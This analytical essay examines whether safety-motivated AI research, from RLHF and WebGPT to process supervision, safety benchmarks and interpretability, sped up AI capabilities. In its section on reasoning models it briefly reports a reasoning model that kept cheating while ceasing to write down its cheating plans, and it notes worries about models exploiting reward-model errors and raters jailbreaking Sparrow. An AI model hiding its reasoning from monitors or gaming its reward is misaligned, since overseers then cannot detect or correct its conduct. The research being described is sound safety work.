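Eliezer Yudkowsky approved of the 2020 summarisation paper by Stiennon and colleagues. He had been warning about AI for many years and had no job at OpenAI to protect, so one would expect him to have complained if the commercial effects of RLHF had been easy to foresee. Learning of his approval in the comments on *What just happened?* made Ngo a little more willing to call RLHF "a reasonable bet at the time".

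The first commenter had told Ngo that Yudkowsky very much liked "the RLHF paper". A second commenter thought Yudkowsky had been pleased specifically by the paper's attention to over-optimisation, and Yudkowsky confirmed this narrower account. He said that this attention was unprecedented at the time, and that it was still unusual for researchers to imagine what might break before they saw it break. The first commenter thought another approving post in the same thread might show that Yudkowsky liked the research more broadly.

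Ngo's small change of mind seems about right. Yudkowsky praised a measurement, and a person can admire how a team tested a method while wishing the team had never developed it. His explanation also came years after the praise, so it is a recollection. Still, he read the paper closely enough to pick out that result, and the commenters who discussed his reaction didn't mention any warning from him that RLHF would make language models easier to sell. Either he missed the danger, in which case it probably wasn't obvious in 2020, or he saw it and kept quiet, which is what Ngo blames others for doing.

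### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Two psychological effects make it hard to reconstruct what was obvious at the time. One is hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in a 1975 paper. In one experiment, he gave students a short account of fighting between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked them to rate the probability of four possible outcomes. One group wasn't told how the conflict had ended. Each of the other groups was told that a different one of the four outcomes had happened.

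Students who read the same account gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent if they didn't know the ending and 57 per cent if they believed the British had won. Believing that a peace settlement had happened raised its estimated probability from 12 to 27 per cent. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still showed the bias. Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 participants in 2021 and found an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, which is substantial for a study of this kind.

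Outcome bias is the separate mistake of judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey tested for it in five studies, published in 1988. In one case, a 55-year-old man had a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Participants read some cases in which the patient recovered and some in which he died, and rated the decision on a seven-point scale from clearly correct to inexcusable.

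Baron and Hershey's participants rated a doctor's decisions more favourably when the patient did well, although they understood that they had all the relevant information the doctor had. When asked, most said outcomes should not count, but they had counted them anyway. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the first study in 2023 with 692 people and found an effect of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation.

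These experiments show that both distortions are common, but not that any particular critic of RLHF suffers from them. Fischhoff could detect the bias because he had a comparison group that didn't know the outcome. A single student who answered 57 per cent might have said the same without being told who won. To show that Habryka or Ngo is biased, someone would need to compare what he says now with what he said before ChatGPT.

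The biases can also make people judge the researchers more leniently. Someone who has watched companies invest heavily in language models may find it hard to imagine them doing anything else, so the boom looks inevitable and the researchers who contributed to it look less responsible. A defender who says that somebody was bound to build ChatGPT may be showing as much hindsight bias as a critic who says that anyone could have seen it coming.

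It is sometimes reasonable to learn from an outcome. The participants in Baron and Hershey's study knew everything relevant that the doctor knew, so the patient's death gave them no new information about the decision. But outsiders don't know what OpenAI knew in 2020, so for them the success of ChatGPT is some evidence that people inside had seen signs of it, though weaker than a memo would be.

### Bad decisions and bad luck

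Suppose a researcher in 2019 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her method will end up in a product that brings dangerous AI 100 days closer, and a 90 per cent chance that it will have no effect. The expected loss is ten days. She thinks that what she will learn is worth 20 days to safety research, so she goes ahead. The product appears, and dangerous AI arrives 100 days sooner.

If 10 per cent was a fair reading of the evidence in 2019, she was unlucky. If the evidence available to her pointed to 40 per cent, the expected loss was 40 days and she made a bad decision. It would have been just as bad if the product had flopped and the decision had drawn no attention.

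On this test, whether the effects of RLHF were foreseeable depends a good deal on the year. In 2017 researchers had used the method to train simulated robots and agents that played Atari games, and even OpenAI's critics doubted that its research led anywhere near superintelligence, so a low estimate of the effects was reasonable. By March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues had reported that labellers much preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 and that the extra training took little compute. Anyone deciding after that to put more work into RLHF should have expected it to help sell language models.

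The size of the reaction to ChatGPT was harder to foresee. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* in 2023 that OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but it had a million users within five days. These employees had the best information and were about to release the product themselves, so it would be unfair to expect the researchers of 2017, or their critics, to have done better.

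GPT-3's builders have less of an excuse. They expected scaling to produce large gains, and some of them thought it might be the fastest route to AGI. Ngo notes that Leike's 2019 forecast of AGI in about six years was too early, but people who believed anything like it had good reason to ask how other companies would respond to the results. Hoffman had described that kind of race two years before.

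### The documents that would help most

Several people say they saw the problem at the time. Habryka says he argued for two years before ChatGPT's release that RLHF would remove an obstacle to commercial use. A former OpenAI researcher recalls telling colleagues that one of the company's safety arguments for moving faster was a terrible idea. Both may be remembering accurately, but Fischhoff's results on hindsight bias are a good reason to check the original messages. If Habryka's messages from 2021 explained how human feedback would make chatbots sell, it would be hard to maintain that nobody could have foreseen the effects. If they expressed only general unease about OpenAI, his critics could fairly say that hindsight has made his memory of them more specific.

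Christiano's internal objections to scaling language models would be just as informative. If he warned OpenAI that bigger models would set off a race, at least one of its leading safety researchers foresaw the effect and the company went ahead. His silence about the same risk from RLHF would then need explaining. If he objected only that bigger models were a poor use of money, his opposition is little evidence of whether he foresaw a race.

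The most useful document may be an internal Anthropic memo from the summer of 2022, when Amodei says he held Claude back because he feared an arms race. A memo giving that reason would show that someone who had helped develop RLHF understood, before ChatGPT came out, what releasing a good chatbot could do. It would also support Amodei's account and make it harder for OpenAI to say that the race took everyone by surprise.

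## Similar language-model projects that drew less criticism

Between December 2021 and December 2022, researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic published six papers that closely resemble the famous cases. Each described a large language model or an assistant built on one and gave a safety reason for the work. Before Ngo criticised all six in *What just happened?*, most seem to have drawn few complaints about the pace of AI. The exception is WebGPT, which a critic accused of speeding up AI before ChatGPT came out.

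### WebGPT

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-only web browser. At each step, the model read a summary of the current page and issued a command, such as running a search, following a link or quoting a passage. When it had finished browsing, it wrote an answer that cited the passages it had quoted. People supplied about 6,000 demonstrations of the task and 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers.

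The published safety reason was truthfulness. A labeller can't easily tell whether an unfamiliar claim is true, but can check whether a quoted source supports it. Nakano and colleagues admitted that judging answers this way also rewards a model for picking whichever sources labellers find convincing. They suggested that debate, with models looking for evidence on both sides, might help.

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3's answer was seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT's answer was that you might cut yourself and that people might be angry with you. But WebGPT's answer to a question about wishes relied on a source it had found and claimed that the power of thought can make them come true. Labellers preferred the best WebGPT version's answers to those of its human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time.

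That version generated 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. This method won 68 per cent of comparisons with a model trained only on demonstrations, while reinforcement learning won 58 per cent, and combining the two added little. The result gives some support to Christiano's view that reinforcement learning itself wasn't essential, although generating 64 answers to every question takes a lot of computation. The reward model had still learned from people's ratings.

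As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and a researcher who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". This is second-hand but plausible, because John Schulman was one of WebGPT's four leads and Christiano thinks Schulman's team built ChatGPT. OpenAI called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT in its announcement, so critics had an obvious reason to look at InstructGPT first.

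The WebGPT paper, public since December 2021, credits Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano in its acknowledgements with suggesting the project. If Ngo is right about the code, that suggestion connects Christiano to ChatGPT more directly than his 2017 paper does. Ngo doesn't mention the suggestion, and recalls Schulman making the safety case.

People did object to WebGPT at the time, but mostly to its live access to the web rather than to its effect on the pace of AI. When OpenAI announced the model, it acknowledged that this access created new risks during training. Nakano and colleagues gave the example of a model that edits Wikipedia in order to cite the result. They thought the danger was very low, because WebGPT could only send searches and follow existing links, but they wanted developers of more capable models to meet a higher standard of proof. A forum commenter replied that even following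 a link can do harm, since on some badly built websites it can log a user out or delete a file.

A later forum argument began with web access and moved on to the pace of AI. It apparently dates from the second half of 2022, since one participant quotes an OpenAI statement from that August as its latest. The main critic was evidently Oliver Habryka, whom a reply addresses by name. He described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and expected others to copy it. He also thought it was among the work that had brought AGI closer the most, partly because it could drastically increase the economic returns from AI. He guessed that the average OpenAI researcher was about ten times as effective at speeding up AI as the average DeepMind researcher.

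His opponent, apparently Christiano, thought an AI clever enough to do harm with web access could probably do harm without it. He would rather have "dumber models doing more useful things" than smarter models in a box, and said he had told the WebGPT team early on that the risk was small. He thought almost all acceleration of AI progress came from training bigger models or from products that generate money and hype. He accepted that WebGPT might attract interest to the field. He could imagine this making its publication harmful overall, but didn't think it had.

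Another commenter pointed out that Facebook had published a language model with access to a search engine six months before WebGPT, so OpenAI was not first. Someone replied that Facebook's system only wrote a query and read the results, while WebGPT could choose which page to visit next.

This exchange provides evidence from the time, which the argument about foreseeability mostly lacks. Habryka didn't predict a hit chatbot, and he particularly disliked the browsing, which ChatGPT left out when it launched. But he said that a project built on human feedback could make AI much more profitable, apparently before ChatGPT showed that it could. Christiano replied that acceleration comes from products that generate money and hype. By that test, WebGPT looks worse if ChatGPT grew out of it.

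### Irving's move to DeepMind

Geoffrey Irving worked on debate and RLHF at OpenAI before moving to DeepMind, which was then paying little attention to language models. The only language work Ngo remembers there from 2018 and 2019 involved virtual characters that followed instructions in game-like worlds. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, doubted that a system could learn enough from text alone, because words would have no connection to anything it had seen or done.

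According to the passage Ngo quotes from Mallaby's book, Irving answered this by reproducing "Language Is Enough", a paper he had written at OpenAI. He argued that language records what people have learned from living in the world, so a model can learn it second-hand.

In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae started work on Gopher. DeepMind trained it late that year and waited until December 2021 to publish the results in *Scaling Language Models*. The stated safety reason was that safe AI requires systems that are good with language, because people and machines will need to discuss subtle instructions in words. Most of the paper is about how performance changes with model size. Bigger models gained most in areas such as reading comprehension and fact-checking, and less in logic and mathematics. The paper also has sections on toxicity, bias, and turning the model into a conversational partner.

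DeepMind didn't offer Gopher to the public. Its influence on products came through Chinchilla, which became the base for Sparrow.

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained Sparrow with RLHF and gave it 23 rules, including bans on threats and financial advice. When raters were given a single rule and tried to get Sparrow to break it, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. In a separate task, they chose the best of several replies. Sparrow could also search the web, and when it cited evidence for a factual answer, the evidence supported the answer 78 per cent of the time. Raters preferred it to versions that relied on prompting or supervised fine-tuning alone. That supports Habryka's view that feedback mattered for chatbots, although the best results combined reinforcement learning with WebGPT's method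 of generating several replies and picking one.

Sparrow had a safety purpose beyond making a chatbot polite. Glaese and colleagues chose conversation as the task partly because they expected that people would eventually supervise AI through discussions with other AI systems, and they wanted to prepare for this.

They illustrate the need with a chat in which a user asks for help finding a boyfriend and then tries to trick Sparrow into behaving badly. One author thought Sparrow had assumed the user was a woman, a second pointed out that it hadn't, and a third noticed a flaw the others had missed. If several researchers can misread a short chat about dating, a single rater is unlikely to do well with anything complicated. This is a reasonable argument for the research, and would be even if DeepMind had no interest in selling a chatbot.

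The Sparrow paper warns that people could use its method to enforce harmful rules, but its discussion of broader impacts doesn't consider whether a better chatbot would speed up AI development. Ngo traces Google's Gemini partly to Sparrow, but DeepMind never opened Sparrow to the public. When Google hurried out its Bard chatbot in early 2023, it used LaMDA, a model from a different part of the company.

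Ngo credits Irving with leading Sparrow. The paper lists him as one of three supervisors and names Glaese and McAleese as technical leads, so he shares the responsibility with people critics hardly mention.

Irving, who had carried language-model research from one leading company to another, later left to join the UK government's AI safety institute. In his explanation for leaving, part of which Ngo quotes in a footnote, he says that technical safety work inside AI companies also speeds up AI. He had hoped the benefits would outweigh this, and thought the arguments for that were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

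### Anthropic's assistants

Anthropic's first paper was also about an assistant. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers used to have a good excuse for not working on alignment directly, because highly capable, general-purpose AI didn't exist, but that large language models had removed this excuse. They therefore set out to build an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless.

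Their simplest method was to write 14 imaginary conversations between a person and a good assistant, about 4,600 words, and place them before whatever the user typed. The model then continued in the same way. Larger models behaved considerably better with this prompt and lost almost none of their ability, while small ones got worse at other tasks, presumably because the prompt interfered.

Askell and colleagues also compared models that learned to imitate good answers with models that learned to judge which of two answers was better. Judging worked much better when quality came in degrees, as with summaries, but made little difference when an answer was either right or wrong, as with a program that passes or fails its tests. This finding helps anyone deciding whether to pay for human comparisons, whatever they plan to do with the model.

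The team recognised this in a discussion of broader impacts, where they wrote that such comparisons "may also be useful for improving AI capabilities, without regard for safety". They published anyway because they thought people had to understand how machine learning works to make it safe. This was more candid than OpenAI's early RLHF papers, which contain no such warning. The warning covers only the technical results, though, and doesn't mention that a good assistant might attract investors.

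Ngo complains that Anthropic was inventing the thing it proposed to align. The company turned a text predictor into a character that people might want to talk to and then studied how to make it behave, rather than making an existing assistant safer. Ngo finds it absurd to call this "tackling alignment directly", given that the result was a predecessor of Claude. His objection to the description is reasonable, but Anthropic didn't come up with conversational language models by itself. Google had announced LaMDA seven months earlier.

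Readers who cared about safety liked the paper. The person who shared it on LessWrong called it "great work" and argued that alignment might be easier than people feared because bigger models responded so well. A commenter, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, warned against this conclusion, since even Yudkowsky, who thinks alignment is extremely hard, would have expected bigger models to understand human values better. The discussion then turned to whether researchers could find those values inside a network. Nobody mentioned the pace of AI, although the paper had raised it.

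*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) appeared about a month after the InstructGPT paper and used much the same method, RLHF, to train an assistant. The main differences were that people held conversations with the model, some of them deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers, and the team retrained the model on fresh feedback every week.

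Bai and colleagues reported that this training improved the model's results on almost all the standard language tests they tried, and was fully compatible with training for specialised skills such as programming. A critic could read this as an announcement that safety training makes models more capable. Anthropic also released much of its comparison data, which Rafailov and colleagues later used to test Direct Preference Optimization.

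*Constitutional AI* (2022) came out about two weeks after ChatGPT. Anthropic wanted to replace human judgements of harmfulness with an AI system's. If a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the model suggests an app, for example, the researchers have the model criticise its answer according to a written principle and then rewrite it. They fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers according to such principles, and its choices replace people's judgements of harmfulness in the reinforcement learning. People still judge helpfulness.

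"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" gives four reasons for its method: to use AI to help supervise AI, to make the assistant less evasive, to make its principles easier to inspect, and to avoid collecting new human labels whenever those principles change. The first is a scalable-oversight argument much like the ones for debate, and the last would appeal to any company that pays labellers.

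Anthropic has said that it trains Claude with this method. Ngo's main objection, that the company left too much of the checking to AI systems, is a serious criticism of the method as safety research. Neither that objection nor his objection that "harmless" often meant politically acceptable is about pace.

### Comparing the six projects

The last column of the table draws only on the documents described here.

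| Project | Published safety reason | Main finding | Link to a later product | Criticism about pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, December 2021 | Truthful answers that people can check | Beat its human demonstrators 56% of the time | ChatGPT, through shared code and staff, according to Ngo | A sharp exchange in 2022, then Ngo |
| Gopher, December 2021 | Safe AI needs systems that can discuss instructions | Size helped reading more than mathematics | Indirect, through Chinchilla and Sparrow | Ngo |
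| Anthropic's first assistant, December 2021 | Tackle alignment directly | A long prompt improved large models at little cost | Claude | The authors' own warning, then Ngo |
| Helpful-and-harmless RLHF, April 2022 | Make the assistant helpful and harmless | Training also improved most language tests | Claude | Ngo |
| Sparrow, September 2022 | Prepare to supervise AI through conversation | Broke its rules in 8% of hostile conversations | Gemini, according to Ngo | Ngo |
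| Constitutional AI, December 2022 | Use AI to help supervise AI | AI judgements could replace human ones about harm | Claude | Little, since Ngo mostly objects to something else |

Most of these projects came after the more famous ones, which is one of several innocent explanations for why they drew less criticism. DeepMind published Gopher a year and a half after the GPT-3 paper, when several companies had already announced models of similar size. Sparrow came six months after InstructGPT. A critic who thinks OpenAI started the race has good reason to spend less time on the laboratories that joined it.

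Timing is a weaker excuse for Bai and colleagues, because they could not have copied InstructGPT in a month. The two teams evidently did the work at the same time. If OpenAI had abandoned InstructGPT, Anthropic would have published a similar method about a month later. By this measure, OpenAI sped up the technique's publication by only a month, and Anthropic, which published second, did not speed it up at all. But if neither team had done the work, the field might have waited another year, which neither company's total includes. This problem underlies Ngo's complaint that safety researchers at each company could use the others as an excuse.

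The lack of a public product better explains why these projects drew less criticism. Outsiders couldn't use Gopher or Sparrow, and Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023, after ChatGPT had already started the excitement about chatbots. If critics respond to actual effects, they should say more about InstructGPT than about Anthropic's nearly identical method, because InstructGPT led to the product that investors noticed. Comparing the two therefore can't show that the scrutiny was unfair, since their consequences probably differed.

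Some critics also object to Anthropic as a company. In *Anthropic*, Matuschak quotes Habryka (as "Oliver at Lightcone") worrying that Anthropic's plan amounts to being the good guys and doing a lot of capabilities research to get a seat at the table. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum say the company pushed the frontier after its leaders had led early investors and staff to believe it wouldn't. Someone who thinks the whole company is speeding up AI has little reason to write separately about its fourth or fifth paper, so counting complaints about papers understates the criticism of Anthropic.

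None of this fully explains why WebGPT drew less criticism. It came before InstructGPT, shared some of its authors, and contributed to the same product if Ngo's sources are right. Habryka had already argued against it. But the arguments about ChatGPT in early 2023 were mostly about RLHF. The most likely reason is that WebGPT's most alarming feature was the browser, and OpenAI had removed it.

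## Benchmarks, step-by-step supervision and interpretability

Sparrow and the early Claude were similar to ChatGPT, so anyone who objected to one had reason to object to the others. Other safety-motivated work looks nothing like a chatbot. Researchers have graded the individual steps of mathematical solutions, written benchmarks for language models, and studied how networks work internally, which is called interpretability. Grading steps may have helped OpenAI develop its reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, yet it seems to have drawn hardly any complaints. Interpretability has a weaker link to anything developers use, but people in the field argued for much of 2023 about whether publishing it was safe.

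### Marking the working

Process supervision trains a model on the steps it takes to reach an answer, whereas outcome supervision uses only the answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates process supervision with a problem that asks for the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5, whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. If the numerator is *x*, then 5*x* = 2(3*x* − 7), which gives 5*x* = 6*x* − 14 and an answer of 14. Suppose a language model forgets to double the 7, writes 5*x* = 6*x* − 7, and answers 7. Under outcome supervision, a program compares this with the correct answer and marks the whole solution wrong. A person providing process supervision reads each step and marks the one with the mistake.

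The labels train a reward model, much as in RLHF, but this one estimates the probability that each step is correct. To score a whole solution, Lightman's team multiplied the probabilities together:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

A six-step solution scores 0.89 if the reward model gives each step 98 per cent, but the score drops to 0.09 if one of those steps gets only 10 per cent. The language model can then write hundreds of solutions and submit the one that scores highest.

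DeepMind had compared the two kinds of supervision a few months earlier, using grade-school word problems from a collection called GSM8K. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, reported the results in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Their long-term safety reason was that people who can follow an AI system's reasoning might be better able to notice when it is using deceptive or unethical means to get a result that looks good.

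The two methods produced similar numbers of wrong answers but differed more in their reasoning. When a reward model helped choose among 96 attempts, a model trained on final answers got 16.6 per cent of problems wrong, and one trained to imitate human-written solutions got 14.8 per cent wrong. Among solutions that reached the right answer, 12.4 per cent of those from the answer-trained model contained a bad step, compared with 3.8 per cent for a model trained on steps throughout. These last two figures are rough. The 12.4 per cent falls to 2.1 if a step counts as bad only when two raters agree, and rises to 22.8 if one rater is enough.

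In 2022, process supervision looked like a safety technique that companies might not adopt. It made the reasoning more trustworthy, but a developer who only wanted right answers could get nearly as many without it, and with less labelling.

OpenAI's paper changed that. Lightman and his co-authors, who included Jan Leike and John Schulman, started from GPT-4 and used MATH, a much harder set of competition problems. They collected about 800,000 step labels, roughly eighty times as many as DeepMind had. To get the most from each label, they mainly showed people wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly. Their best reward model picked a correct solution for 78.2 per cent of 500 held-out problems. On recent science and mathematics exams that GPT-4 couldn't have seen in training, it scored 72.9 per cent, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model trained on outcomes.

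That comparison wasn't quite fair, because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. So the team used the large step-marking model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on identical sets of solutions. The models trained on step labels did better with every amount of data the team tried.

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, at least in mathematics, and hoped this would encourage companies to adopt it. They also published PRM800K, their dataset of 800,000 labels. Because these labels could be used to improve chain-of-thought reasoning, anyone who had kept quiet about chain-of-thought prompting for fear of speeding up AI had as much reason to object to their release.

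### From marked steps to reasoning models

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. The best evidence that process supervision contributed to o1 is that Hunter Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju and Karl Cobbe worked on both, and OpenAI lists them among o1's foundational contributors. TechCrunch reported in 2025 that Lightman's mathematics team was considered instrumental to the company's reasoning models. "Let's Verify Step by Step", the 2023 paper on process supervision, had also described using reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the solutions as "a natural next step", which the team had deliberately not taken.

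None of this shows that OpenAI used step labels to train o1. The company hasn't published enough about the training for outsiders to know, and a team can learn a great deal from a project without reusing its technique.

DeepSeek was more forthcoming. Its paper on R1, a leading reasoning model, lists process reward models among the approaches that didn't work, so at least one such model managed without them. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a step was right, and worried that the model would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also objects that a learned judge of steps can be gamed in a way that a program checking answers can't. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step graders do poorly on problems harder than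 those in GSM8K and MATH.

Other researchers kept the step labels but generated them without people. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several methods that descend from OpenAI's. One of them, Math-Shepherd, judges a step by having a model finish the solution many times from that point. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step looks sound, and if none do, it probably contains a mistake. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) introduced OmegaPRM, which does this more efficiently and, as the title indicates, is meant to make models better at math. These methods are cheaper, but they lose much of the original safety rationale, which was that a person had read each step and found it acceptable.

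Later work has also weakened that reason. In 2025 Bowen Baker, a co-author of the OpenAI paper, reported with colleagues that when they penalised a reasoning model for writing down plans to cheat, it often kept cheating but stopped writing the plans down. Rewarding reasoning that looks good may therefore make the reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

Process supervision probably did more for capabilities through the people it trained and the problems it drew attention to than through the labels themselves. The effect is real, though nobody could say by how many weeks it sped up progress. It is reason enough for a critic of RLHF to discuss it, but Ngo's *What just happened?* leaves it out. The most direct complaint is a sentence or two in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which says that people increasingly use "scalable oversight" to mean feedback on steps and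 better mathematics scores.

### What safety benchmarks measure

*Safetywashing* is mostly about benchmarks. The paper uses the term to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, and it examines how often benchmarks make this easy.

They took 26 chat models and 12 ordinary capability tests, including MATH and LAMBADA, on which GPT-2 had done so well. They combined the results into one capability score per model, weighting the tests so that the score captured as much of the variation between models as possible, about 71 per cent. For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by capability score and by benchmark score, and calculated the correlation, a measure of how closely the two rankings agreed. If four models come first, second, third and fourth on capability, and first, third, second and fourth on safety, the correlation is 80 per cent.

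The table gives some of the results. The authors reversed scores where necessary, so a higher score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What a high score should show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
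| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions, for oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −87.5% |

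For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5 per cent on average. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measure general capability. Several of the researchers had a stake in the result because their group has made many benchmarks, but they didn't give those benchmarks special treatment. Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author, had led the work on ETHICS and on ImageNet-A, an image test whose correlation was 97.9 per cent.

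These figures are good evidence that a company can raise its score on many safety tests just by training a bigger model, but not that the tests sped up AI progress. Ranking existing models shows which abilities tend to go together, without making any model more capable. The clearest case is WMDP, whose correlation is strongly negative only because ignorance about weapons counts as safe. If it were scored like an ordinary exam, its correlation would be about +87.5 per cent, and its effect on AI progress would be the same.

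A low correlation does not make a project harmless either. A company that can finally get its models to resist jailbreaks may feel able to sell a more powerful one. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful if researchers hold the model fixed. The Brier score, which measures how well a forecaster's stated confidence matches what happens, had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy across language models, but Ren and colleagues accept that it can fairly compare two calibration methods on the same model. They doubt that researchers will keep to this once a benchmark becomes popular, because improving the model is an easy way to improve the score.

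### When measuring helps the companies

A benchmark can speed up AI only by changing what people do. It might give developers a target or persuade investors that progress is faster than they had realised.

MATH is a well-documented example of a benchmark that developers used as a target. OpenAI took the 12,000 problems for its step labels from MATH, including most of the original test set, and kept the remaining 500 for testing. DeepSeek and others later reported scores on the same 500. MATH and MMLU, the 57-subject exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, are only marginal cases of safety-motivated research. Hendrycks led both projects and later ran the Center for AI Safety, but neither paper gives safety as its main purpose. OpenAI would probably have lost little time without MATH, because competition problems are easy to find and it had already made its own math dataset, GSM8K.

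GPQA fits the definition better. The paper says that the benchmark's difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments". AI companies now routinely cite the benchmark when they announce a new model.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, measures what it calls time horizons. It times skilled people on a range of tasks and uses those times to find the length of task that a model completes half the time. If a model nearly always finishes ten-minute tasks, finishes half of one-hour tasks and almost never finishes eight-hour tasks, its time horizon is about an hour. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. This trend is useful both to governments that want to know when AI systems might do long stretches of work unsupervised and to anyone raising money. In January 2026 the venture capital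 firm Sequoia cited it in an essay urging founders to build businesses around long-running agents.

That essay shows that investors use the measurement, but they could also look at products and sales figures, and Sequoia had many other reasons to invest in AI. To show that METR sped anything up, a critic would need an example of an investor or company that changed its plans because of the chart. The case for publishing a measurement is also stronger than the case for publishing a training technique, because a government can't respond to progress it doesn't know about.

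Two disputes about Epoch AI show that people sometimes criticise measurement. Epoch studies trends in AI and received much of its money from the safety funder Open Philanthropy. In November 2024 it released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems by professional mathematicians. The best models could solve fewer than 2 per cent of them. The following month OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about a quarter. Epoch disclosed only after that announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

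Some of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around o3's launch. He said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see.

Most of the complaints were about the secrecy and whether o3's score was fair, so they don't count as scrutiny of AI's pace. But a LessWrong user who publicised the matter also argued that contractors should be told if a company might use their work to advance capabilities, so that they could refuse. OpenAI could have benefited without training on the problems. If a model trained with one method solves 40 of 300 research-level problems and a model trained with another solves 55, the company knows which method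 to fund. But OpenAI could have hired mathematicians itself to write similar problems, so Epoch probably saved it months at most.

The second dispute began in April 2025, when Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, all formerly of Epoch, announced a company called Mechanize. It makes simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents, and eventually aims to automate all human work. Oliver Habryka took this as roughly confirming that Epoch's research had been contributing to capabilities work.

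Mechanize doesn't claim a safety purpose, so the complaint is about Epoch. Mechanize's founders had spent years at Epoch learning what limits AI progress, partly funded by people who wanted to make AI safer, and then set out to remove one of those limits. Irving's move to DeepMind had a similar effect, since he took OpenAI's confidence in language models with him. But Epoch published most of what it learned, and other companies sell similar training environments, so Mechanize is weak evidence that Epoch's reports themselves sped up AI. The criticism was prompt and angry, apparently because the critics had thought of the founders as colleagues.

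### From induction heads to a new architecture

In one clear case, interpretability research influenced model design. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how language models learn from the text they are given. The Anthropic team studied attention heads, which let a transformer, the kind of network behind GPT-3 and nearly all its successors, look back at earlier tokens. Some of these, which the team called induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the same word will follow it again. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", they favour "sat".

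Models can continue a repeated sequence using two attention heads in different layers. One records, at each token, which token came before it. The other, called an induction head, uses that record to find where the current token last appeared and copies what came next. Induction heads appear quite suddenly early in training, just as the model gets much better at using its context. In small models, disabling them greatly reduces that ability. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that the evidence for large models was mostly correlational. They argued that reverse-engineering models could help people find safety problems and anticipate new ones, and that studying one sudden change closely might help explain how dangerous abilities could emerge abruptly.

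Nine months later, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this work to design an alternative to the transformer. A transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models keep a running summary instead, and their computation grows almost in proportion to length, but they were worse at language. To find out why, the researchers tested them on a puzzle based on induction heads, in which a model reads a string of letters containing a special marker and has to recall which letter followed the marker. Random guessing scored 5 per cent, two existing state space models scored 36 and 7 per cent, and attention scored 100 per cent.

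The team concluded that the existing designs couldn't remember particular tokens or compare them across a text. It built a new layer, H3, that could do both and also scored 100 per cent. On ordinary web text, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 24.0 for the better of the two older designs and 20.6 for a transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers reached 19.6, better than the transformer.

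The link is unusually well documented because Fu and colleagues cite the Anthropic paper as the source of the puzzle. But they also used an older memory test, and much of their paper describes an algorithm that runs state space models faster on existing chips and does not draw on interpretability.

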